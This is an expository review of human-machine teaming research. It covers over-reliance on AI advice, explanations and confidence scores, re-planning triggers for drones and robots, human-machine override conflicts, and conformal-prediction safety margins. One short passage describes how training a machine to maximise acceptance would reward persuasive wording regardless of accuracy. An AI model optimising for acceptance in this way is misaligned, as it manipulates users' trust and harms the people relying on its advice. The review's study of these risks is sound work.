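*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision when that is inappropriate. How often it happens varies greatly. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI.

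Recent experiments suggest that explanations mostly make people accept more advice, although many designers hope they will solve both problems. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

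Explanations still improved overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, because most of the advice was right. Someone who accepted all of it would have scored 75%, while the four groups' averages ranged from 62% to 67%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation helps people find errors.

The experiment also tested whether people benefit from seeing the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants who saw them rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% without them. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen cases in which agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Agreement might be a better guide in real use, but both assessments came from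 the same model and could share the same mistake.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with 320 people who predicted students' results or adults' incomes. A neutral written explanation made them follow the AI more often, but no type of explanation, including those with more persuasive wording, significantly changed their accuracy. About 23% of participants who saw persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral ones or none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

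Longer explanations are no safer. In a study of 301 people described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations increased participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with little experience of AI may be especially easy to mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, inexperienced participants who saw a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong.

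Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. By this standard, the runway assistant's explanation should help, because a controller can quickly compare an aircraft's speed and position with the claim that the take-off window is too short. A paragraph about why a scan looks suspicious may be much harder to check. Designers should therefore show people where to find the evidence and keep any argument short.

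### Confidence displays, before and after retraining

A confidence score should show people which recommendations to check first. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which such scores helped people adjust their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation.

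People can learn what a misleading confidence score means if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) asked 200 people to judge from the score alone whether an AI's answer was right. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants largely failed to learn the pattern.

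This creates a problem when the maker retrains the machine. In the experiment, an answer with 60% confidence was nearly always right when it came from the well-behaved AI and nearly always wrong when it came from the overconfident one. After an update that changed the scores this much, a user's experience would mislead them. Real updates probably change the scores less, but real users also learn more slowly. Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in a few minutes, while someone using a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases would need about 250 cases to see that many.

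The maker can correct the confidence scores before release so that recommendations scored 90% are still right nine times out of ten. It should also check this separately for important groups of patients. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% at one displayed score takes about 200 cases with that score from each version.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Many designers prefer to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. In a study reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people estimated quantities after seeing a number that could sway them. On average, their estimates were 51% as far from that number as the true value was when they saw the number before the relevant information, and 68% as far when they saw it afterwards, so the number had less influence when it came later. The number was not AI advice, but the result supports letting people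 see the case before the machine's answer.

People who make their own judgement first are still influenced by advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already given their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either one. It is dangerous when the AI is badly wrong and the expert was right.

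The results for whole decisions are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer or wait for the advice has reduced over-reliance more reliably than giving them explanations. But it also cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they went first and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, so the trial does not support always making clinicians go first.

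One reason may be that the clinicians influenced the AI. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that in a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had been instructed to reason independently. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use as a check, and its agreement could make the clinician more confident in a mistake.

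For important decisions that are not urgent, it is probably best for the person and the machine to each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. This would be too slow for a controller with a minute to act, but the controller could practise it in the simulator.

### When the advice adapts to the user

McDermott and colleagues ask for machines that adapt to individual users' needs but also behave predictably under all circumstances. These aims can conflict if, for example, the runway assistant gives shorter explanations to controllers who accept its advice quickly. A controller who sees a short explanation cannot tell whether the case is simple or the assistant has changed its style, and a colleague taking over the position may misread the screen. Designers can limit this confusion by keeping warnings, confidence scores and reasons in a fixed format, and by changing other features only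 between shifts and with notice.

The machine's target for adaptation matters even more, because acceptance can rise without the advice getting better. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, acceptance rose from 64.9% with the plain recommendation to 74.1% when people saw both the separate assessments and explanations, although the advice was equally accurate in both groups. For every 100 recommendations, people accepted about seven more correct ones and two more wrong ones. The new display would do more harm overall if accepting wrong advice were more than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

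Training a machine to maximise acceptance would reward wording like this, whether or not it helped people judge the advice. Tying designers' bonuses to acceptance would do the same. Better targets are the rates at which people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, measured separately with seeded cases.

After an update, even guidelines that the design once satisfied may no longer hold:

| Guideline | What an update can change | What to recheck |
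|---|---|---|
| State reliability by situation | Errors move to different cases | Error rates in each situation |
| Show confidence | The same score means a different accuracy | Accuracy at each displayed level |
| Give reasons | Reasons become more persuasive or harder to check | Acceptance of correct and wrong advice |
| Alert people in time | Alerts come later, or more of them stay hidden | Time left to act, and which alerts people miss |
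| Offer real alternatives | Options become too similar or take longer to appear | Differences between options, and the time taken |
| Let people override | The machine returns to a plan they rejected | Rejections in a simulator |

Engineers can check error rates, confidence scores and most alert timings by running the new version on old cases, so they should do this after every update. Tests with people cost more, and are most important when an update changes the wording or layout of the advice, or moves errors into cases that people have stopped checking.

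## What should trigger a new plan

A controller can accept a sound recommendation that becomes wrong a minute later because a pilot slows down or fog comes in. A re-planning trigger is a defined condition, such as one of these changes, that makes the team stop following its current plan and form a new one. If there are too few triggers, the team keeps following a plan that no longer fits, but too many would constantly interrupt people, who may start to ignore them.

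### The MAPE-K loop

Engineers often build self-adapting systems around a standard design called the MAPE-K loop. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans the change and executes it. The K stands for the knowledge that all four steps share, such as the mission's goals and the current state of each machine. The system decides whether to trigger a new plan mainly in the analysis step.

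In *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) give the example of one of their rescue drones, which detects fog, starts to fly lower and slower, and sends the operator an explanation. The operator knows a storm is coming, so she tells the drone to stay low but return to its original speed. The drone had responded sensibly to the fog, but it had no information about the storm.

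In the standard loop, the machine does all of this alone. In 2022, Cleland-Huang and colleagues proposed an extension that involves people in every step. The machine also monitors people's instructions and response times, while people watch the machine directly and on a screen. Both check whether the plan still works, and either can propose a change. They then carry out the new plan together or divide the work. The shared knowledge includes each person's understanding of the mission, which the machine can record only in part.

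People and machines go through this loop at very different speeds. Cleland-Huang and colleagues leave at least 10 seconds between a drone's requests for help with an image, so the operator has time to answer. But when a person and a drone work against each other, flight commands must go out in less than half a second.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Possible new plan |
|---|---|---|
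| A change in the world | Fog reduces visibility | Fly lower and slower |
| Low machine confidence | A drone may have found a person in the water | Ask the operator to look |
| A change in the person's state or availability | The operator has begun to answer late | Send fewer requests, or bring in a second operator |
| Behaviour the machine did not predict | A pedestrian leaves the expected path | Leave more room |
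| Conflict between plans | A pilot tries to land while the autopilot climbs | Give one of them control |
| A missed deadline | Nobody answers a request in time | Follow a default agreed in advance |

One event can set off several triggers. Fog makes images harder to interpret, so the drones ask for help more often, the operator falls behind, and some requests go unanswered. Engineers who test each trigger separately could miss this.

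The operator's state is probably the hardest to measure. Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose a workload score. With their example weights, each drone in the air adds 4 points, each new high-priority alert adds 3, and each time step the operator takes to reply adds 1. An alert's contribution shrinks by 30% with each time step. If the score passes a limit such as 60, the drones could stop requesting decisions and only report their actions.

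This would prevent a bottleneck, but it would remove the human check when the operator is busiest, which may be when the drones face their hardest cases. The score measures workload, not attention, so a complacent operator who instantly approves everything would seem to have time to spare. Cleland-Huang and colleagues have not validated the score with people, and they consider the right limit an open question.

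### What happens when a drone asks for help

When a drone finds a possible victim, its software calculates two scores. Confidence is the estimated probability that the object really is a person. Certainty reflects how far that estimate can be relied on, given noise in the image and distribution shift, which here means a mismatch between the current conditions and the data used to train the software. A request for help then works like this:

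1. The drone compares both scores with set limits. It ignores a sighting with very low confidence, and takes no action on one with low confidence but high certainty.
2. If confidence and certainty are both low, the drone raises an alert and asks the operator for help.
3. The operator watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting.
4. If she confirms it, the drone can begin to track the person. If she rejects it, the system sends the drone her answer.
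5. If she does not answer within the waiting period, the system logs her failure to respond and hands the decision back to the drone.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about what the drone should do next. In one example, it decides by itself to track the victim, but in their decision graph for the same task, it takes no action unless the operator confirms the sighting. Tracking seems the better default for a possible drowning, because the drone can stop at any time, whereas flying on could mean losing the victim. Dropping a flotation device, however, could get in the way of a rescue boat that has almost reached the person. A reasonable rule would let the drone take only actions it can easily reverse until the operator answers.

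Choosing the length of the waiting period is also a safety decision. Cleland-Huang and colleagues would adjust it to the operator's workload, but extending it for a busy operator could delay help for a drowning person too long.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculated when a robot that has failed at a task should ask a person what went wrong. They expressed costs in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair costs 11 including the correct one that has to follow, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask when the probability that its own diagnosis is right is below

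(8 − cost of a question) / 8.5 = (8 − 3) / 8.5 ≈ 0.59.

If a robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts on the diagnosis and 5.4 if it asks the operator. At 80%, the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the loss assigned to a question is 6 because the operator is busy, the robot should ask only when its diagnosis has less than a 24% chance of being right. This protects a busy operator more gradually than cutting off all questions at a fixed workload.

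The formula needs a trustworthy estimate of the robot's accuracy, and the robot's stated confidence may not provide one. Pathak and Krishna tested six open AI models that interpret images and text, and found that the models' stated confidence did not help predict whether they were right. The models often answered that they could not determine the cause when this option was listed last. Listing it first cut such answers from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of six combinations of model and failure type. The models also did not ask questions less often when a question cost four times as much.

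Pathak and Krishna conclude that the trigger for a new plan should use measured accuracy and explicit costs. This seems right, although their evidence comes from fairly small models, simulated failures and a script in place of the human. Engineers would also have to remeasure accuracy after every update.

Sometimes the robot should check another sensor before it interrupts anyone. When objects slipped from the robot's grip, a classifier using force measurements identified the cause with 99% accuracy, but no classifier using camera images got above 55%.

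### When people and machines keep overriding each other

A person and a machine can keep reversing each other's decisions. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies close to a river to get better images of the bank. Sunlight reflected from the water disturbs its sensors, its altitude fluctuates, and a safety routine starts to land it in the river. The operator orders it to climb. When the drone resumes control, the same thing can happen again.

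In the two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots tried to raise the aircraft's nose while automated software repeatedly pushed it down. When a person and a machine counteract each other like this, the machine's actions often prevail because it acts faster.

A person and a machine can each follow a sensible plan and together cause a crash. A pilot was flying one of Cleland-Huang and colleagues' aircraft by hand when it unexpectedly reported a critically low battery. The pilot switched to hovering to land at once, but the autopilot responded to the same warning by climbing to return to the launch site. The pilot overrode it but now had to land from much higher, and the motors failed on the way down, probably because of the battery. Cleland-Huang and colleagues think the aircraft would probably have landed safely at the first attempt if the autopilot had not intervened.

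To detect such a cycle, the system has to record who gave each command and look for opposing commands about the same thing, such as altitude. One rule might trigger a new plan when the machine reverses a person's command and the person restores it within 20 seconds. This would miss a slow cycle, such as a drone that drifts back to the same riverbank every few minutes, so the system should also count reversals at the same place over the whole mission. Even a fast detector would have been too late for the low-battery aircraft, because a single exchange used up its margin. For emergencies like that, designers need to decide in advance who has control.

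The simplest way to break the cycle, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggested in 2022, is to reduce the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. On the 737 MAX, an equivalent rule would have stopped the automatic nose-down commands once the pilots had repeatedly opposed them. But the operator then has to do the machine's work, and the cycle can resume as soon as she hands control back. The riverbank drone's new plan should also remove the cause, for example by keeping the drone away from the water while the sun is low.

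In 2024, Cleland-Huang and colleagues described a gentler method for disputed sightings. When the operator rejects a sighting, the drone uses her answer and the location when calculating its confidence in later sightings. Its confidence eventually falls below the limit, and it stops asking her about that sighting, at least for a while. The operator gets fewer repeated questions, but if her first rejection was a mistake, the drone may ignore a real victim. Letting rejections expire after a few minutes would reduce this danger. By then, the team had partly implemented these decision graphs but had only planned its general tool for resolving such conflicts.

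### Surprise as a trigger

A machine that predicts what people will do can also use its own failed predictions as a trigger. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this idea to a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone assumes that the person is heading for a known place and usually takes a direct route. The probability of each possible step u is proportional to

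e^(β × Q(u)).

Here Q(u) is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal, and β measures how well this model describes the person. The drone predicts a narrow path when β is high, but its predictions spread out in all directions when β is zero, because every step is then equally likely. After each step, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten possible values of β.

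A simpler version has only two possibilities, in which the model of the person is either good or poor. Suppose that the drone's belief that the model is good starts at 0.90. The person then turns aside, which has a probability of 0.05 if the model is good and 0.40 if it is poor. The new belief is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.045 / 0.085 ≈ 0.53.

If the person does something equally unexpected again, the belief falls to

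(0.53 × 0.05) / (0.53 × 0.05 + 0.47 × 0.40) ≈ 0.12.

Two surprising actions are enough to make a confident prediction doubtful, but only if earlier evidence fades. Otherwise, after 20 ordinary steps, the belief would be so close to 1 that it would take six surprising actions in a row to bring it below 0.30. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift slowly back towards an even spread, which gives older evidence less weight.

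The drone in Fisac and colleagues' work replans continuously instead of waiting for its confidence to cross a threshold. It rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. As its confidence falls, the person's predicted positions spread out, more points fail this test, and the drone leaves more room. The 1% limit applies to the most dangerous moment on the path, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the drone can change course before it reaches the danger.

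The method was tested on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed around a simulated drone. In one setting, people stepped around spilled coffee that was missing from the drone's model. The drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, and it stayed farther away and arrived sooner than drones with fixed high or low confidence. When people walked to a destination that was missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. It had no clear advantage when the model of the person was complete.

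The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that real people don't either. That may be reasonable for a tiny drone, but it is much less reasonable for a large robot in a narrow aisle.

Slow calculations also limited this approach. In demonstrations, they meant that robots had to move slowly and could deal with at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran many simulated futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which was about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Their robot updates its predictions 125 times a second, and in demonstrations it moved safely among several people with different destinations.

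Repeated surprises can also be a sign that people's habits have changed. If a warehouse robot's confidence in its predictions drops for nearly everyone at the same corner, workers have probably found a new route. The robot can replan around each person, but its maker also needs to correct the prediction model. Fisac and colleagues suggest using low confidence to decide when to re-estimate the model's parameters.

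### Missed triggers and false triggers

A sensitive trigger catches problems early but interrupts sound plans more often. Suppose a robot observes one action per second, the actions are independent, and surprising actions have the same probabilities as before. The table shows what happens if the robot replans after one, two or three surprising actions in a row.

| Surprising actions needed | Average time to detect a poor model | Average time between false triggers when the model is good |
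|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 in a row | 9 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 3 in a row | 24 seconds | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A person walking at 1 metre per second covers 24 metres before the strictest rule responds, which is much too far for avoiding collisions. Real robots observe people many times a second and can react sooner. But successive observations are then closely related, so one step around a puddle can produce a run of surprising observations.

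The best threshold depends on what the trigger does. If it only makes the robot slow down, a false trigger every 7 minutes may be acceptable. If triggers at the same rate call an operator who supervises ten robots, she will get a false call every 42 seconds on average and will probably stop taking the calls seriously. So a robot could have a sensitive trigger for slowing down and a stricter one for calling a person.

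The harm a missed trigger could do matters too. Cleland-Huang and colleagues would set low confidence thresholds in a search for a drowning victim, so that the operator sees more doubtful sightings, and higher ones for a routine task such as labelling objects in a scene.

### Preventing rapid switching

With a single threshold, a machine can keep switching between two plans. In the example with the walking person, suppose the robot is cautious whenever its belief that the model is good is below 0.50. Two surprises lower the belief to 0.12. Five ordinary actions, each with a probability of 0.95 if the model is good and 0.60 if it is poor, raise it to 0.58, and the robot returns to its normal plan. One more surprise lowers the belief to 0.15, and the robot becomes cautious again.

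Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for changing plan and for changing back. Suppose the robot becomes cautious when the belief falls below 0.30 and returns to normal only when it rises above 0.80. The robot now needs eight ordinary actions to return, which raise the belief to 0.85. A single surprise then lowers it only to 0.41, so the robot keeps its normal plan.

A minimum dwell time makes the machine keep a new plan for a set period, such as 10 seconds, so that people have time to understand the change. The minimum should not apply to urgent hazards, since a robot that has just changed its route still has to stop if somebody steps in front of it.

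Both methods can also hide a real warning. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot tasked with putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot's confidence fell slightly below a possible stopping threshold as it tried to grip the bottle, then recovered once it had a grip. A rule that ignored short dips would have let it continue. But its confidence fell again as it put the bottle down, and it failed to place the bottle securely, possibly because of the awkward grip. The first dip looked like a false alarm but may have been an early warning of this failure.

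While the team works out a new plan, the machine needs a fallback, which is a simple action that keeps the risk low. A drone might hover, land or return to its launch site, but none of these is always safe. Landing was the wrong fallback beside the river, as was climbing to return home with a failing battery. Designers should specify the conditions under which each fallback is safe and provide another for when those conditions aren't met.

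### Who may authorise the new plan

The machine can reasonably approve small, reversible changes, such as slowing down in fog, within limits people have already agreed. A person should normally approve any change to the mission's goals and any action that is hard to undo. In one example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the operator orders a drone home when its battery falls to 15%. The system prepares a replacement without being asked, but launches it only after she approves.

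The machine also has to distinguish people who are authorised to instruct it from people who are not. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a method in which the operator sets penalties for executing, asking about and refusing different kinds of instructions, and the robot chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. The method treats an instruction from an unauthorised person as unsafe, and it penalises asking about unsafe instructions because a person who insists may get the robot to carry them out. In a hospital, for example, a visitor should not be able to change a robot's route just by repeating the request.

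A machine's authority can change as evidence accumulates. When Cleland-Huang and colleagues first tested the system that reserves airspace for each drone, they wanted a message about every request and authorisation. After validating the system, they let it run in the background and show details only when somebody asked. Such a change is sensible if somebody makes it deliberately and reconsiders it after an update. If operators approve requests without reading them, the machine gains the same authority without anyone deciding to grant it.

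### Checking whether the new plan is better

A new plan can be worse than the old one. Statistical model checking can test the new plan by running many random simulations of a model and counting how often they meet a requirement. According to *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (2021), exhaustive checking covers every state of the model and gives stronger guarantees, while statistical checking gives an estimate with a stated margin of error and confidence level.

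*Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital robot that escorts a patient to the waiting room, accompanies a doctor to collect equipment, and then brings the patient to the doctor's office. The mission succeeds if the robot completes every step within a time limit. Suppose the probability of success must be above 0.90, and 372 of 400 simulations succeed. The estimated probability is then 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.905 to 0.955. The plan passes because the whole interval is above 0.90.

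The result is reliable only if the model is accurate. Bersani and colleagues represent a person's free will with probabilities, such as the chance that a patient who is told to walk will refuse. If real patients refuse more often than the model assumes, a plan can pass the check and still fail on the ward.

These simulations can take too long for a robot that has to respond quickly. In *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming*, Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues (2026) use a faster predictor trained on earlier simulation results. When it predicts trouble, the system looks for a change that balances the robot's performance with people's comfort. Statistical model checking then assesses the change separately, without delaying the robot.

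In a test of this approach on 1,000 mission configurations for healthcare robots, the optimised versions had significantly better estimated performance overall, and formal checks confirmed an improvement in 75% of them. This is encouraging, but about 250 had no confirmed improvement, and an improved mission can still fall short of its safety requirement. Because the checks run separately, a robot may already be following a plan when a check finds a problem with that plan.

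The fast predictor can cause both kinds of trigger error. The robot replans needlessly if the predictor wrongly predicts that a mission will fail, and follows a bad plan if it wrongly predicts that the plan will succeed. Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Augment, Improve*, try to correct the second kind of error by retraining the predictor after failed adaptations. A slower reference model checks each new plan. If a plan does not meet the requirement in this check, the system generates 50 similar situations, uses the reference model to label them with the correct success probabilities, and adds them to the predictor's original 500 training examples.

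Benecchi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the hospital mission, with a required success probability above 0.90. They counted how many of 100 adaptation requests led to a plan that met this requirement, retrained the predictor after failures, and ran the same requests again. The reported gains of 6.89% and 10.88% are average increases, in percentage points, in the share of requests that met the requirement. The first test used another predictor, trained on twice as much data, as the reference. The second used statistical model checking, which took about 16 seconds per check on average. The 10.88 figure may be an error, because the three ways of choosing new training examples gave gains of 10.00, 10.33 and 11.33 points in the second test, which average 10.55.

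Retraining would reduce failures from 50 of the 100 requests to about 40, which is a useful but modest gain. The method would probably help less in new situations, because the test reran the same requests.

Benecchi and colleagues also assume that the reference model is accurate. If doctors begin to take a different route or patients become less willing to follow the robot, the reference model could be wrong too, and retraining would pass its errors on to the predictor. Doctors also have to get used to the updated predictor after each retraining, possibly in the middle of a mission.

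## Safety guarantees when people react to the machine's behaviour

A hospital robot's model of doctors becomes wrong if they start to take a different route, and sometimes they change because of the robot. Suppose engineers film people walking past a robot that always keeps 2 metres away. People rarely stray more than 0.6 metres from the paths the robot predicts, so the engineers let it pass closer. Some people now hurry, step aside or stop, and they stray farther from the predictions than they did in the films. The engineers could film again and set a new margin, but this would change the robot's behaviour again, and people would then change theirs.

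*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Fisac and colleagues avoided it by assuming that people do not react to their drone. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues try to keep a safety guarantee valid while the margin and people's behaviour both change. Their method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a record of past errors to set a margin for the next one.

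### Conformal prediction

Suppose the engineers have recorded 99 encounters. For each one, they note the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions at any moment, then sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest. They want a margin that will cover the next error with a probability of 95%. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rule. With K recorded errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is the pth smallest error, where

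p = (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The guarantee follows from ranking the next encounter's error together with the 99 recorded ones. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The argument works for any prediction method and any pattern of errors, though bad predictions produce wide margins. With fewer than 19 recorded errors, however, p is larger than K and there is no finite margin at the 95% level.

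The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters the engineers might have recorded. The margin from any one set will usually cover about 91% to 98% of future encounters.

### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent encounters under the same conditions satisfy this assumption.

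A change in the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, violates the assumption that new encounters will be like the recorded ones. Suppose the margin was set at 0.6 metres, the 95th smallest error in 99 recorded encounters, and closer passes under a new policy make everyone stray 0.2 metres farther. The margin now covers only encounters in which the error would have been 0.4 metres or less under the old policy. If that was true of 75 of the 99 recorded encounters, coverage falls from 95% to about 75%. Recording more encounters under the old policy would not help, because it would only describe the old behaviour more precisely.

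Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new behaviour, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If no event becomes more than 10 percentage points more or less likely, a 95% margin still covers at least 85% of encounters. But engineers can seldom know this distance before they try the new policy.

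A larger safety margin does not always make a system safer. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system that is always safe under the policy that produced the data, but that a controller using a margin calculated from that data can push out of its safe region. The controller's model has the wrong direction for the effect of its control input, so near the boundary a larger margin makes the controller push harder the wrong way. This example involves no people, but a robot that slows down to be careful could similarly encourage people to step in front of it.

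### Updating the margin in small steps

The 2025 method changes the margin gradually and adds an allowance for how people might react to each change. It needs a fixed predictor of people's paths, an allowed failure probability, and a starting margin that is large enough to be safe. It also needs a number, κ, that limits how much farther people might stray for each metre by which the margin changes. The engineers then repeat these steps:

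1. Run the current plan many times and record people's paths.
2. Calculate q, the margin that would have been sufficient under this plan.
3. Calculate a new margin that covers q and the possible reaction to the change.
4. Make a new plan with this margin and check that it is feasible.

Step 3 is circular, because the size of the reaction depends on the new margin. If r is the old margin, the new one must satisfy

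new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − r|.

When κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is no larger than r, and

(q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is larger than r.

Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, people's behaviour required only 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.25. The new margin is (0.8 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.04 metres. With the margin reduced by 0.96 metres, people might stray up to 0.24 metres farther, which would require 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04 metres. If the next recordings showed that people needed 1.2 metres, the margin would increase to about 1.25 metres. Such a large overshoot would also suggest that κ was too low.

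Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also describe a slower version that computes the new plan for each candidate margin and measures how much the plan changes. It therefore doesn't need to estimate how much the plan changes with the margin, which is one of the two estimates that make up κ. It still needs the other, which is how much people's paths change with the plan.

### How far people might shift

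The second estimate is the hard one. The method assumes that a small change in the robot's actions causes at most a proportionally small change in a person's next step. Over 50 steps, the possible differences in the person's behaviour can add up to 50 times the effect of a single step if earlier differences do not grow, but to more than 1,100 times if each step can enlarge them by 10%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound can be far too cautious even for moderately long plans.

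They suggest estimating the limit by trying a range of margins and measuring the steepest change in people's paths. This is more practical, but the estimate can also be wrong, which lowers confidence in the guarantee. For example, if the estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, 95% confidence becomes 90%.

Real people may not react in proportion to changes in the machine's behaviour. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down slightly may decide to cross in front of it instead of waiting. A tiny change in the car's speed then changes her position by several metres, and no useful value of κ would cover this. The assumption of proportional reactions seems more reasonable for how far people step aside than for whether they cross.

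### What the guarantee promises

In both of the method's experiments, the target was for each new margin to keep at least 90% of encounters safe, with 95% confidence. To reach that confidence with 1,000 recordings, the method sets q at the 939th smallest error, higher than the 900th or so that would be enough on average. The confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the chance that every margin meets the target could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so engineers who want a guarantee for the whole series need a stricter setting.

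One unsafe encounter in ten would be unacceptable in a hospital corridor, but stricter limits require much more data. The method's formula requires at least 150 recordings per update for a limit of one in ten, and about 1.5 million for one in 1,000. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a sharper formula in a similar method for teams of robots. That formula would require only about 3,000 recordings for a limit of one in 1,000, although the margin would then equal the largest error in the set. It would still require billions of recordings to meet the targets used for aircraft.

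Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the margin converges to a stable margin if one exists and κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from the stable margin by at most 2κ / (1 − κ). When κ is 0.25, this factor is 0.67, so the distance shrinks by at least a third with each update. When κ is 0.6, the factor is 3, and the proof does not rule out growing swings.

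Mahrous and Di Pietro find a similar limit for predictions that change what they predict, such as a bank's forecasts of who will repay a loan. They measure sensitivity by L, the largest shift in people's behaviour per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no finite amount of data can guarantee a useful margin in every such setting. If L is below 1, the data needed grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − L)², so an L of 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as an L of 0, and an L of 0.9 requires 100 times as much. Some settings may be easier, but the result suggests that engineers should try to make the machine less disruptive to people before they collect more data.

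### Simulated pedestrians and drones

The 2025 experiments involved no real people. In one, a simulated car drove past a simulated pedestrian who walked at a steady speed and moved away from the car according to a formula. By design, the predictor did not account for this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the car had to stay at least 0.8 distance units from the pedestrian.

The method's margin fell from its cautious starting value and settled at about 0.78 units, while the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region in at least about 90% of runs. Two simpler methods that never updated their data used a margin of about 0.54, and the pedestrian left the predicted region in nearly every run. A third method updated its data each round but did not allow for the pedestrian's reaction. It failed almost completely in the early rounds and recovered only once its margin had settled. The safety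 guarantee fails whenever the pedestrian leaves the predicted region, even if there is no collision.

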